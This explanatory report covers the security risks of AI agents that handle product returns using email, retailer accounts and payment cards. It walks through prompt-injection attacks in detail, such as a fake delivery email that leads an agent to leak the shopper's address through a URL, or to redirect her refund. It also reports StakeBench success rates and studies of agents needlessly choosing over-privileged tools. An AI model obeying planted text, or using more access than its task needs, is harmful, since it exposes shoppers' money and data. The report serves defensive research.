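# Security of shopping agents that use email, order histories and payment credentials to process returns

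## How a software agent returns a purchase

A returns agent is software that sends back a purchase and obtains the refund for a shopper. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read an email or web page and write a reply. Unlike a plain chatbot, the agent also takes actions, such as searching a mailbox, clicking through a website or filling in a form. The retailer's own customer-service software is separate and acts for the shop.

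In May 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2024), asked his audience in *Google I/O 2024* to imagine the company's assistant, Gemini, returning a pair of shoes that did not fit. Gemini would search the inbox for the receipt, take the order number from the email, fill out the return form and book a UPS pickup. Pichai presented this as the kind of problem Google wanted to solve, not as a product. Such an agent poses a security risk because it may have access to a mailbox that holds far more than receipts, and to a store account that can also place new orders and pay for them with the saved card.

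The running example is a small return with invented numbers. A shopper has bought two pairs of shoes for running and wants to send one pair back for an $80 refund. Her mailbox holds 30,000 messages, four of which concern this order: the confirmation, the receipt, the dispatch notice and the delivery notice. Her account with the retailer lists 120 past orders, and the card she has saved for online shopping has a $5,000 limit.

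### From order number to refund

The agent starts by finding the order. It can get the order number and price from either the confirmation email in the shopper's mailbox or the order history in her retailer account. Neither record shows which of the two pairs she wants to return, so she has to tell the agent.

The agent next checks the return window, the period in which the retailer accepts goods back. The rule is usually on a page anyone can read without logging in, but the date from which the days run is private, so the agent has to get it from the receipt or from the retailer's or carrier's delivery record. *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?*, a joint project of Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes an agent that fetches the return policy for an imaginary dishwasher and checks it against the purchase date. The agent also has to read the terms of the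 particular order, which may differ from the general policy. Amazon, for example, is testing lower prices for customers who give up the right to return an item, according to Boston 25 News' *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* (2026).

The agent opens a return request in the retailer's system, which may offer more than one way to do so. Amazon's *Returns*, a guide to the company's Buy with Prime service for other merchants' shops, directs customers to the online returns centre through their order confirmation email. Amazon's *Manage returns* describes another route, a link in the order details that leads to the customer's Amazon account. The confirmation email can therefore provide both the order number and the link to the returns centre.

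The retailer then asks for a reason and offers remedies. Lazyweb's *Return Refund Selection*, a third-party capture of Amazon's screens, shows a six-step flow. On an early screen, the customer says why they are returning the item and how Amazon can make it right, and on later screens they choose where the refund goes. The retailer provides the options, but only the shopper knows the reason and their preference. An exchange is more complicated because it amounts to a new order and may cost extra. The choice of refund destination also deserves attention because whoever makes it controls where the money goes.

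The retailer or its carrier issues the return label. Buy with Prime offers returns with a printed UPS or USPS label, or with no label or box. An agent can get the label or drop-off instructions and send them to the shopper, but the shopper still has to print the label or go to the drop-off counter.

After that, a person has to pack the shoes. An agent can book a pickup, as Consumer Reports imagined for the dishwasher, but it cannot check what goes into the parcel or what happens to it at the other end. Boston 25 News visited a warehouse of Happy Returns, a company that handles returned goods for retailers. Workers there scan a QR code on each item and place it on a robot, which carries it to the right box for shipment to the retailer. They also watch for "decoy returns", in which a customer keeps the product and sends back a cheaper lookalike. Software can flag a mismatch, but a worker makes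 the final decision. Happy Returns' chief operating officer says that, by the company's own figures, fraud affects one in ten returns. A shopper with two similar pairs of shoes at home could be flagged for sending back the wrong pair by mistake, and her agent would have no sign of the problem until the refund failed to arrive.

An agent needs two sources to confirm a refund. The retailer can report, by email or on the order page, that it has issued the refund, but only the bank or card issuer can show that the money arrived. Twin's *Track and verify ecommerce refunds from Gmail*, a ready-made agent that users can copy, compares the two. In its sample output, the agent checks 47 refund emails against a card statement. Of those refunds, 41 match a credit, four are recent and still pending, and two never arrived. Twin's counter shows no runs of this agent, so the sample output illustrates the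 check but doesn't prove that it works.

Consumer Reports sorted five shopping tasks by difficulty and rated only returns "high", its top rating and one level above making a purchase. It explained that returns have conditional rules about time windows and eligibility, and that the agent must coordinate with both the retailer and a logistics firm and match payment records to delivery records. A purchase carries more obvious financial risk, but a return involves more parties and takes longer.

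### Browser, connector or retailer's interface

An agent can reach these services in three ways, and a single product may combine them.

The most general way for a software agent to return a purchase is to operate a web browser in which the shopper has logged in. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes how its product does this. The agent takes screenshots of a browser window to navigate the page, clicks buttons and fills in forms. When a site requires a login, the agent pauses and the shopper takes over the browser to type the password, during which time the system captures no screenshots. Cookies persist from one session to the next. A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website leaves in the browser after login so that the visitor doesn't have to enter the password again on every page. While it lasts, the shop treats whoever controls that browser as the customer.

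Google's Auto Browse, an agent inside the Chrome browser, works in much the same way. It simulates keyboard and mouse input, as Jacobs reports in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*. It can also log in to sites if the user gives it access to Google Password Manager, according to The Independent's *Google Gemini can now do digital chores for you* (2026). Working through the browser is useful because any shop with a website has the order history, return form and label somewhere on its pages, so the shop need not build anything new.

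A connector links the agent directly to another account, so the agent receives data without reading a screen. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a Gmail connector, which lets the agent search the user's mail for information relevant to a request. Connecting to Gmail is easier for Google because it owns both the mail service and the agent. Its agent Gemini Spark runs on Google's servers and connects to Gmail with no set-up, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026). Some connections also allow changes to the mailbox. Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* lists archiving and deleting messages among the things a user can do by voice. For the running shoes, a mail connector would provide the order number, the link to the returns centre and, some days later, the refund notice. It would not open the return unless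 the shop accepts requests by email.

The remaining method is to call an interface that the retailer provides for software, usually called an application programming interface (API). The agent sends a defined command instead of looking for a button. For the shoes, the command might be "open a return for the second item of this order". A hybrid form now exists in which a web page itself offers commands to the agent. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that each website decides which tools to provide and that they work within the user's signed-in session, and gives updating a shopping cart as an example. Google has developed a Universal Commerce Protocol with several retailers, which is meant to cover customer service as well as buying. As of late 2026, it is hard to find a large retailer that publicly advertises an interface that lets an outside agent open a return.

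### The terms of access

The three methods differ in which credential the shopper has to hand over. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of identity or authority, such as her store password or the session cookie that stays in the agent's browser after she logs in.

An access token is a revocable credential that a service issues to software in place of the user's password. If a shopper gives a returns agent a token for her mailbox and changes her mind a month later, she can revoke the token without changing her password.

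Each token has a scope, the list of things it permits. Users may be able to choose what to permit. For example, people who connect their email to Meta's agent Muse decide whether it may only read their email or also send messages for them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

Users grant software this kind of limited access through the OAuth standard. When a returns agent needs to read a shopper's email, it sends her to her mail provider's page. She logs in there, sees a request for permission to let the software read her messages, and presses "Allow". The provider then issues the agent a token limited to that permission, so the agent never handles her password.

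Least privilege is the principle that a program should get only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For example, Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. At shops that do not accept Link directly, Stripe issues the agent a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase, so a thief who later obtained the card number would have little use for it. Under strict least privilege, an agent returning the running shoes would have access to only four messages and one order, plus any notices the return produces. It would not be able to charge the card, since the money is coming back.

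Prompt injection lets an outsider direct an agent by planting text in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose the shopper receives an email disguised as a delivery notice, with a line telling any assistant that reads it to send the refund to a different account. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because a language model takes in its user's request and the email as the same kind of text, with no reliable barrier between them. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that Google warns that web pages can contain instructions designed to manipulate agents. OpenAI lists prompt injection among the risks of its site tools, along with exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

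### What consumer products could do in late 2026

Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (November 2026) described Meta, OpenAI and other companies rolling out agents that shop for consumers, not necessarily with retailers' support. Most of the publicity about these agents concerns buying. There is little evidence about returns, and much of it comes from users or marketing copy.

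The best case on record is one user's account. Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, told CBS News in *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (2026) that she used to skip returns to Poshmark and Etsy because they were a nuisance. She now gives them to Fo, an agent made by Wajo, and has got $250 back. Wajo also keeps human assistants on call for cases where an institution has no website or blocks agents, and its founder, Shivani Poddar, calls such systems "still very hybrid". How much of the $250 the software recovered by itself is unknown, and no documentation from Wajo has surfaced that would settle it. Pine, another maker of assistants, claims more in its advertising, where its content strategist, Lisa Wei, writes that an AI assistant can handle the calls and chats with Amazon's customer service and follow up until the refund comes through.

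Meta's Muse appears to have the features needed to handle a whole return, but Meta does not list returning a purchase among its tasks. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, connect to email and use stored passwords that Meta says the agent cannot see. It checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. Returns are mentioned only in the purchase protections attached to Link, which include no-fee returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. These are benefits for the shopper to claim, and they are not evidence that Muse will claim them.

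The capabilities of OpenAI's products vary with the kind of browser they use. ChatGPT agent has a logged-in browser and a Gmail connector, the parts a return needs, although OpenAI does not promise in describing them that they can handle returns. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work is much more restricted. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it does not accept credentials, sign in to websites or complete payments, and the task stops if a site requires any of these. It could read the shoe shop's return policy but not open the shopper's account, although ChatGPT may use a connected app if one can do the task. OpenAI's help pages confirm that the company has retired Atlas, its own browser with a built-in agent.

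Google has the pieces of the shoe return that Pichai sketched in 2024, but there is no public evidence that it sells them as one finished service. Auto Browse reached Chrome on Android by October 2026, and Financial Express' *How to use Gemini on Android for automatically filling forms, navigating websites* (2026) lists groceries, bookings and long forms among its uses but does not mention returns. The agent hands control back to the user for password sign-ins, payments and final order confirmations. Gemini Spark has access to the user's mailbox, but shopping on the user's behalf was still only planned when Google announced it in May 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* (2026). Google also promised that Spark would not spend money or send emails automatically, as Brown (2026) noted in *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive'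 AI agent to manage your Gmail*.

Amazon differs because its assistant belongs to the shop. In October 2026, Amazon said that Alexa for Shopping could handle more than 100 everyday actions, and its examples include "Where is my refund?" Amazon's help page *Shopping with Alexa+* also lists "Where are my returns?" Both questions concern the last stage of a return, and neither page gives a command for starting one. Outside agents cannot simply fill this gap because, according to CBS News, Amazon is among the companies that have banned bots from conducting transactions for consumers.

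Reliability is harder to judge because recent public tests of agents processing returns are hard to find. The Verge tested a range of AI browsers in December 2025 and found that none performed complex tasks dependably. Even finding the right emails or ordering shoes led to mistakes and repeated questions (The Decoder, 2026, *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*). Models have improved a great deal since then, so the test provides little evidence about agents of late 2026. Melissa Bridgeford, whose company Wizard Commerce builds shopping agents, told a conference panel in June 2026 that there was still no agreement on how to handle fraud, refunds and returns (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*).

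For the $80 shoes, a cautious product of late 2026 could probably find the confirmation email, read the policy and perhaps fill in the form. It would probably stop for the shopper to sign in, confirm the request and pack the box. Apart from the packing, most of these stops come where continuing would require another credential or more authority than the maker has chosen to give the agent.

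## Why more access makes the agent more useful and easier to attack

If an agent has to ask the shopper for an order number, a password and a card statement, the shopper still does much of the work. The agent's developer can remove each of these requests by connecting the agent to one more account, but an attacker can use the same connections.

The argument that usefulness and exposure rise together has three premises:

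1. A return draws on records that several parties hold.
2. Each source the agent can reach by itself saves the shopper an interruption.
3. Each source also adds something to steal, a way in or a way out.

All three hold, though not equally well, so when a maker gives the agent more access to help the shopper, some of that access also helps an attacker.

The mail provider, the retailer, the carrier and the card issuer each hold some of the records needed to return the running shoes. Other errands are similar. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* gives the example of renewing a driving licence, for which an agent might need the user's calendar, medical records and bank statements. A shop's own assistant, such as Amazon's, is a partial exception, since the shop already has the order and refund records.

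Giving the agent more access does reduce interruptions, up to a point. Privacy International, a critic of these products, accepts in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that they become more useful as they get more and better data. But the gains shrink with each connection. Once the shopper connects her mailbox, she no longer has to search for the order number. Connecting her retailer account also saves her from signing in and filling out the return form, but the order number it contains is one the agent already has. Access to her card statement saves her only a one-minute check at the end.

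Some shoppers will also refuse to connect the agent to their accounts, so it will not save them any interruptions. In an experiment in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants were less willing to use an agent that drew on personal data without regard to their privacy preferences than one that respected those preferences or did not personalise at all.

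The two connections that save the most work in a return, the mailbox and the retailer account, are also among the most valuable to an attacker. The mailbox contains private information, and anyone who knows the shopper's address can email malicious instructions for the agent to read. The order history in the retailer account is mainly useful as data to steal, since it shows the shopper's 120 past purchases. The shop's public returns policy contains nothing worth stealing, but it is outside text and could also carry malicious instructions. Permission to send email gives an attacker a way to get stolen data out.

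Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told IT Brew that he had seen working concepts of an attack in which a fake listing tricks a shopping agent into sending the seller the user's card details and bank credentials (*AI shoppers open the door to a world of uncertainty*). The agent can send them because it has access to both. He named no product, so his account shows that the attack is feasible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

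### Whittaker's "root permission"

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has argued since 2025 that agents need a dangerous amount of access. At the SXSW festival that March, she described an agent that books a concert for a group of friends. It would need the user's browser, card details, calendar and messages. To work across all of them, it would need "something that looks like root permission", as Jennings-Trace reported in *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*. The root account on a Unix computer can do anything on the machine, and Whittaker has compared root permission to the master key to a house.

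Whittaker explained the danger in more detail at a United Nations conference in July 2025. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) contains the transcript. She said that agents open up "a fractal number of attack surfaces" and gave the example of booking a restaurant. The agent reads the opening hours on a website, asks the user's friends when they are free, reads their replies and looks for a table. At every step it acts on text that somebody else wrote. If an attacker hides an instruction in what looks like a friend's reply, the agent may follow it, and it already has access to the user's card and messages.

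Meredith Whittaker's argument applies to shopping too. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that the company's Copilot assistant would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wanted what. Whittaker responded by listing what Copilot would need, including her credit card, browser, Signal account, home address, calendar and the ability to message her siblings (The Next Web, *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*).

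Encryption does not solve this problem, because the agent has to read a shop's order page in plain form even if the page reaches it over an encrypted connection. According to Slashdot's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026), Whittaker pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that an attacker who hijacks an agent's context window, the text the model is working on at a given moment, does not need to break the encryption.

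Most returns agents do not literally have "root permission", and Whittaker conceded in the July talk that she was using the term loosely and that not every agent technically has root access. A token for reading a shopper's email does not give the agent control over the shopper's laptop. Privacy International notes that ChatGPT agent runs on a virtual machine on OpenAI's servers. A return also requires less access than Whittaker's examples, since the agent does not need to message friends or use a calendar, except perhaps to schedule the pickup.

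A weaker version of her claim is still serious. Software that can open several accounts can carry data from one to another, even if each account is well protected. Whittaker has an interest here, because Signal's promise to its users depends on keeping other software out of their messages. She wants developers to be able to exclude agents altogether. But when her interviewer asked whether she objected to agents as such or to how companies build them, she called it "an implementation concern", which leaves open the possibility of an agent with much less access.

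### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", identifies three kinds of access that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send data out. An agent with all three can follow instructions in an attacker's text to find the user's private data and send it out.

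Suppose the shopper asks her agent to find the receipt for the running shoes. It searches the mailbox for "running shoes" and finds the four genuine messages and a fifth from an attacker, disguised as a delivery notice. In the fifth, the attacker tells the agent to look up the shopper's home address and recent orders, add them to the end of a URL, and open it to "confirm delivery". When the agent does so, the attacker's server records the full URL, including the private data, even though the agent has sent no email and made no payment.

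The trifecta's outward part, the ability to communicate externally, is easy to underestimate because an agent without permission to send email can still leak data. Willison points out that any web request can carry stolen information, even one that only loads an image, and so can a link that the agent gives the user to click.

Willison listed 14 cases from April 2023 to February 2025 in which he had seen this kind of attack affect products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This suggests that removing one part of the combination can be enough to prevent the attack, an idea behind several designs for safer agents. He warns users who connect tools from different makers, because no single vendor controls the combination and so none can fix it.

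Unlike Whittaker, who worries about how much access an agent has, Willison worries about the combination. On his account, an agent could read every message the shopper has ever received and still be safe from this kind of theft, provided that outsiders could not put text in front of it or it had no way to send anything out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) makes the same point, describing the trifecta as a property of the agent's combined capabilities rather than of any single action. For example, a shopper might connect her mailbox in March and then complete the trifecta by turning on web browsing in May, though neither decision looks reckless.

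Disconnecting an account in the middle of a task stops the agent from reading more, but what it has already read stays in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat each kind of access as lasting until the system discards that context. An agent that gives up its mail token after finding the receipt still has the receipt and anything else it opened during the search.

The trifecta describes data theft, so it doesn't fully cover returns, where a thief may only want the $80. To redirect the refund, an attacker needs to get text in front of the agent, and the agent must be able to choose where the money goes, but no private data has to leave. Parkinson and colleagues partly cover this case by adopting a broader rule, the Agents Rule of Two, which counts any power to change something alongside the power to send data out. But the rule forbids only the combination of all three parts,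 and an attacker could divert a refund with two.

### Counting the routes

Long before language models, security researchers called this kind of exposure a system's attack surface, which is roughly all the points where an outsider can put something in, take something out or make the system act. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally, and *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed comparing versions of a system by counting their "attack opportunities".

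Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later made the definition exact. As Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing (2008) set it out in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications*, the attack surface is the subset of a system's resources that an attacker can use to damage it. The resources are of three kinds:

- **Methods** are the functions through which data enters or leaves. In a returns agent, they would include the mail search and the function that fills in a form.
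- **Channels** are the connections through which an attacker reaches the system, such as a network socket. The agent's links to the mail provider and the retailer are the nearest equivalent.
- **Untrusted data items** are things that persist between uses and that the system reads or writes, such as files and cookies. An attacker can leave something in a file for the system to read later. An email waiting in the shopper's mailbox does the same job.

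To measure the attack surface, Manadhata and colleagues divide the damage an attacker could do with each resource by the effort of gaining the access needed to use it. They then add up these ratios separately for each of three kinds of resource. Other things being equal, a function that runs with root privileges scores higher than one without, because an attacker who takes it over can do more damage.

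Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a returns agent. The illustrative count below is much cruder, but it shows how the possible routes multiply. It treats a route as one untrusted input, one private asset and one outward channel, the three parts of the trifecta, and multiplies the number of each.

Suppose a product-search agent reads product pages and customer reviews, knows the shopper's home address and can make web requests. A returns agent reads incoming email, the retailer's pages, messages from marketplace sellers and the carrier's tracking pages. It has access to the mailbox, order history, home address and saved card. It can send data out through web requests, return forms, outgoing email and payments.

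| Agent | Untrusted inputs | Private assets | Outward channels | Possible routes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product search | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Returns, full access | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Returns, without the card and so without payments | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Returns, also without the power to send mail | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |

Removing the card and outgoing mail eliminates 40 of the 64 routes. The agent can still find the order, read the policy and fill in the form, although it might need the card for a refund. Because the counts are multiplied, a new connection also adds more routes to an agent that already has many connections. A third untrusted input would add one route to the search agent, while a fifth would add 16 to the returns agent with full access.

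These figures do not measure risk, so the returns agent is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous as the search agent. Manadhata and colleagues call simple counting "naive" and "misleading" because it assumes that all resources contribute equally. Anyone can easily email the shopper, whereas planting text on a carrier's tracking page might require breaking into the carrier's systems. A thief could do more with a card that has a $5,000 limit than with a list of past shoe orders. Some of the 64 routes hardly make sense. For instance, sending the contents of a mailbox out through a card payment would require a payment field that the attacker could read.

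The total also depends on how items are grouped. Counting the retailer's product descriptions and customer reviews as two inputs instead of one would raise it from 64 to 80, even though the agent hasn't changed. A single defence may close many routes at once or make all of them slightly harder to use, and the count doesn't reflect either effect.

### Access granted and access needed

The strength of the argument also depends on its assumption that the agent needs the access it has. Usually it needs far less. Only four of the shopper's 30,000 messages have anything to do with the running shoes. The rest add to her exposure without saving her any interruptions, and a narrower permission could keep them from the agent without making it any worse at its job.

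There is good evidence that this kind of excess access is normal. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and judged that 50 of them requested more data than they needed. The source code was not available, so they relied on the apps' own descriptions, but two of the researchers labelled the apps independently and then compared results. The duration of access is also a problem, since they report that most providers let an app keep its access until it has gone six months without using it.

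Agents have the same problem in a worse form. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the typical agent as having access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them, and cites OpenAI's advice that users turn on only the connectors a task requires. That advice makes the shopper responsible for least privilege. In a programming example from Parkinson and colleagues, an assistant summarising the open issues in one code repository needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can reach.

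Agents also use access they don't need, even without an attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of them could do the job. Six models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The best three, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so in less than 10%.

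The models became less careful when tools failed. The tests made the narrow tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five cases, but it switched to a powerful tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 cases and after trying two in 35. Newer models may do better, but retailers' websites do time out, and an agent with both a narrow order lookup and a fully logged-in browser could easily use the browser when the lookup fails. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports similar behaviour on phones, where agents granted apps too many permissions in ordinary pop-ups that no attacker had tampered with.

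Sometimes users can't give an agent less access because no narrower permission is available. Li and colleagues describe a travel feature that needs only flight confirmations but has to request all of the user's email, because Gmail's interface has no smaller option that would work. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is more basic, because an ordinary permission scope covers a type of action but not its details. It can let an agent transfer money, but it can't limit the transfer to $100 to Bob. For the shoes, it could let the agent open returns, but it couldn't limit the agent to returning one pair with the refund going to the original card. The paper concludes that agents working under such scopes are "overprivileged by design".

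Narrowing access also takes effort, because what counts as excessive changes with the task. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that an action by an agent's add-on skill can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. A shopping agent needs to read the card statement when it looks for the refund, but not when it checks the return window. If the shopper decides to exchange the shoes for a more expensive pair, the agent also needs a way to pay. Somebody has to foresee these changes or deal with them as they come up. Users who face a stream of permission requests tend to agree to them, and Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

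An agent can't complete a task if its permissions are narrowed too far. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) set permissions separately for each of a set of synthetic office tasks. This removed 84.4% of the attack surface, weighted by severity, but left 21% of the tasks without a permission they needed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. It also explains that developers grant broad access because it preserves the flexibility people value in agents.

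Li and colleagues built a program that runs on the user's own device, fetches the data and passes on only the part an app needs. In their study of 100 people, participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse its narrow requests than the usual broad ones. Asking for less access may therefore not make an agent less useful, since a shopper who would never share her whole mailbox might well share four messages.

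Sharma and colleagues go further and remove separate permissions. Each service receives the user's request, works out which actions it implies, and asks the user about any others. In their tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered or unauthorised calls. However, every shop and bank involved would need to run its own language model, and the system assumes that the request is unambiguous. "Send back the running shoes", for example, is ambiguous if the shopper has just bought two pairs.

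Parkinson and colleagues propose putting a price on access. The agent starts with very little access and pays for more out of a limited budget. The price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the trifecta's three dangerous parts that the agent would then hold. The multiplier is 1.5 for one part and 3 for two, and the system refuses the third. The idea is untested. It would also be a problem for a returns agent, which needs all three parts to finish the job in one session because it reads outsiders' email, handles private orders and has to submit a form.

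For a single $80 refund, limiting the agent's access may not be worth the effort. In the ten minutes it takes to build a mail filter and look for a narrower permission, the shopper could fill in the return form herself. The agent's maker can set up these limits once for all its customers, but it will probably hear about a failed return the same day, while excess access may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

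## How attackers' text reaches the agent, and how often it works

Whether a returns agent obeys text an attacker has planted depends on the model, the software around it and what the attacker asks for. In recent tests, attack success rates ranged from zero to 100%.

### Instructions and data in one text

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. A mail program can store a message containing the words "delete everything" without deleting anything, because it treats the message as text to display. A language model receives instructions and data together as one text, which it continues, and it acts on requests in plain language because its makers trained it to.

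Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, describe an agent's work as a loop. The user makes a request, *x*. At each step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*, such as a web page, and chooses an action *a*. It bases that choice on the whole history so far:

*h*ₜ = (*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

In the running shoes example, *x* is "return the running shoes", *o*₁ might be a list of emails, and *a*₁ might be opening one of them. The shopper's request and an attacker's email are both items in the history, so both can influence what the agent does next. Observations also stay in the history, so a line in an email the agent opened at step 2 can still affect the form it fills in at step 9.

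Developers can label each piece of text as coming from the user or from a website, and train models to notice the labels. This helps, but the labels are only more text in the model's input, so they don't guarantee that it will ignore an attacker's instructions. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) argues that such weaknesses are better understood as insecure features than as bugs to patch, because following instructions in ordinary language is also what makes the models useful. A shopping agent can't complete a return if it ignores every instruction in outside text, since it has to act on lines such as "take the parcel to any UPS counter" on a retailer's page.

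Attackers can inject text directly, by typing it into the agent's input box, or indirectly, by leaving it where the agent will find it. With a shopping agent, the shopper does the typing, so the relevant attacks here are indirect.

### Where a returns agent meets other people's text

Attackers can get text to the agent most easily by email, as with the false delivery notice that turned up in the search for the shoes' receipt. The seller writes the product page, which the agent may open to check a size or find the return terms. Any customer can write a review. An agent returning shoes has little reason to read reviews, but it might if the shopper wants to exchange the shoes for something better.

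Messages from a marketplace seller are harder to handle safely, because they arrive during the return from someone the agent is supposed to deal with, and the seller loses a sale if the return succeeds. Return instructions on a large retailer's own website are the hardest text for an outsider to alter. But the agent has more reason to obey return instructions than any other text, and an attacker who can't change the real ones can still email false ones.

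Attackers can also influence an agent through images. Wang and colleagues gave an agent three packs of the same cola to choose from and added false promotional badges to the photograph of the least popular pack, changing nothing else. The agent chose that pack in 77% of runs, up from 10% without the badges. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the agent chose it in 23% of runs. The experiment was small, with one agent, one kind of product and 30 runs per condition, but it suggests that filtering only the text on a page would miss attacks made through images.

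### What an attacker could want from a return

An attacker could supply a false return address or label for a pair of shoes. The shopper packs the box herself and might notice, though few people check the address on a label their own agent has sent them. The attacker would get the shoes, and the shopper would probably lose her refund because the retailer would never receive the parcel.

If the shop lets customers choose where a refund goes, an attacker can redirect it by getting the agent to change one field in a form. Even more simply, a dishonest seller can keep the $80 by misleading the agent into treating the return window as closed or the return as already complete.

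The agent might change the email address on the shopper's store account or send the attacker a login code from her mailbox. Either could let the attacker take over the account, and he would then no longer need the agent.

The shopper's name, address, phone number and 120 past orders would help an attacker write a convincing fraudulent message later. Stealing this data need not interfere with the return, so she may never find out.

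A new purchase puts the most money at risk, because the saved card has a $5,000 limit. An attacker can disguise it as part of an exchange, in which the agent would place an order anyway.

Researchers have tested close equivalents of most of these aims on shopping agents. Diverting a refund or a returned parcel is the exception.

### Planted reviews in a simulated shop

The most relevant test is StakeBench, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026. They used a working but sealed-off online shop with search, reviews, customer accounts and a checkout. For the indirect attacks, they limited the attacker to what an ordinary reviewer or seller can do, such as writing a review, setting its rating or editing product details. They combined 22 attack templates with 12 product categories to make 264 cases, and ran each case three times on each of four agents, for 3,168 runs. The agents were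 two browser-operating programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each tested with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. A run counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action, not just discussed it. GPT-5 judged the runs, and human annotators who checked half of them agreed with its verdict on attack success in 91% of cases.

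Planted text succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent. The rates for particular aims varied far more:

| What the planted text made the agent do | NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | NanoBrowser, Gemini | BrowserUse, GPT-5 | BrowserUse, Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Publish the shopper's address or other personal details | 0% | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| Publish order or payment data | 3% | 53% | 0% | 11% |
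| Change the delivery address or another order detail, version A | 0% | 83% | 3% | 83% |
| Change the delivery address or another order detail, version B | 17% | 83% | 89% | 86% |
| Buy the attacker's preferred product, version A | 83% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Buy the attacker's preferred product, version B | 89% | 75% | 89% | 53% |
| All planted-text attacks | 42% | 69% | 53% | 54% |

In the address test, the shopper asked the agent to find a product, check recent reviews for problems and buy it with her saved details. One review was written to look like a notice about a delivery fault and asked the agent to post her address and contact details in a public review. Agents running on GPT-5 complied in none of their 72 runs, while those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in more than a third of theirs.

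BrowserUse with GPT-5 resisted version A of the order-changing attack almost every time but fell for version B in 89% of runs. The two versions had much the same aim but different pretexts, so the result for version A doesn't show that GPT-5 protects order details. Even an attack success rate of zero shows only that an agent resisted one pretext, and an attacker can try another.

Attacks worked best when they resembled what the shopper had asked for. In a separate comparison, the planted text recommended a rival product. The attack succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when the rival was in the same category as the product the shopper wanted, and in 31% and 28% when it was in a different category. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, BrowserUse complied in 6% of runs and NanoBrowser in 28%.

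The shopper's wording also affected how often attacks succeeded. One attack worked in 78% of runs when the shopper described her situation as urgent and let the agent complete the purchase with her saved details. The rate fell to 66% without the permission to buy and to 61% without the urgency. People in a hurry are presumably also the most likely to use an agent.

These attacks are hard for the user to notice. Those aimed at the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the assigned task in fewer than one run in five. A user who checks only that the right product arrived will miss most of them.

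Wang and colleagues suggest that their rates are a lower bound for more capable agents. One attack succeeded in 97% of runs when they started BrowserUse directly at the planted text, compared with 71% when the agent had to navigate there from the shop's home page. Some attacks had failed only because the agent got lost first. Better navigation could therefore raise the rates, but newer models may also be better at refusing, and this test can't show which effect is larger. It used two models, both from 2025, with no added defences. The researchers also kept only attack templates that had worked reliably in trials on other models, so the figures don't represent the full range of attacks a scammer might send.

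### Instructions that stay in the agent's memory

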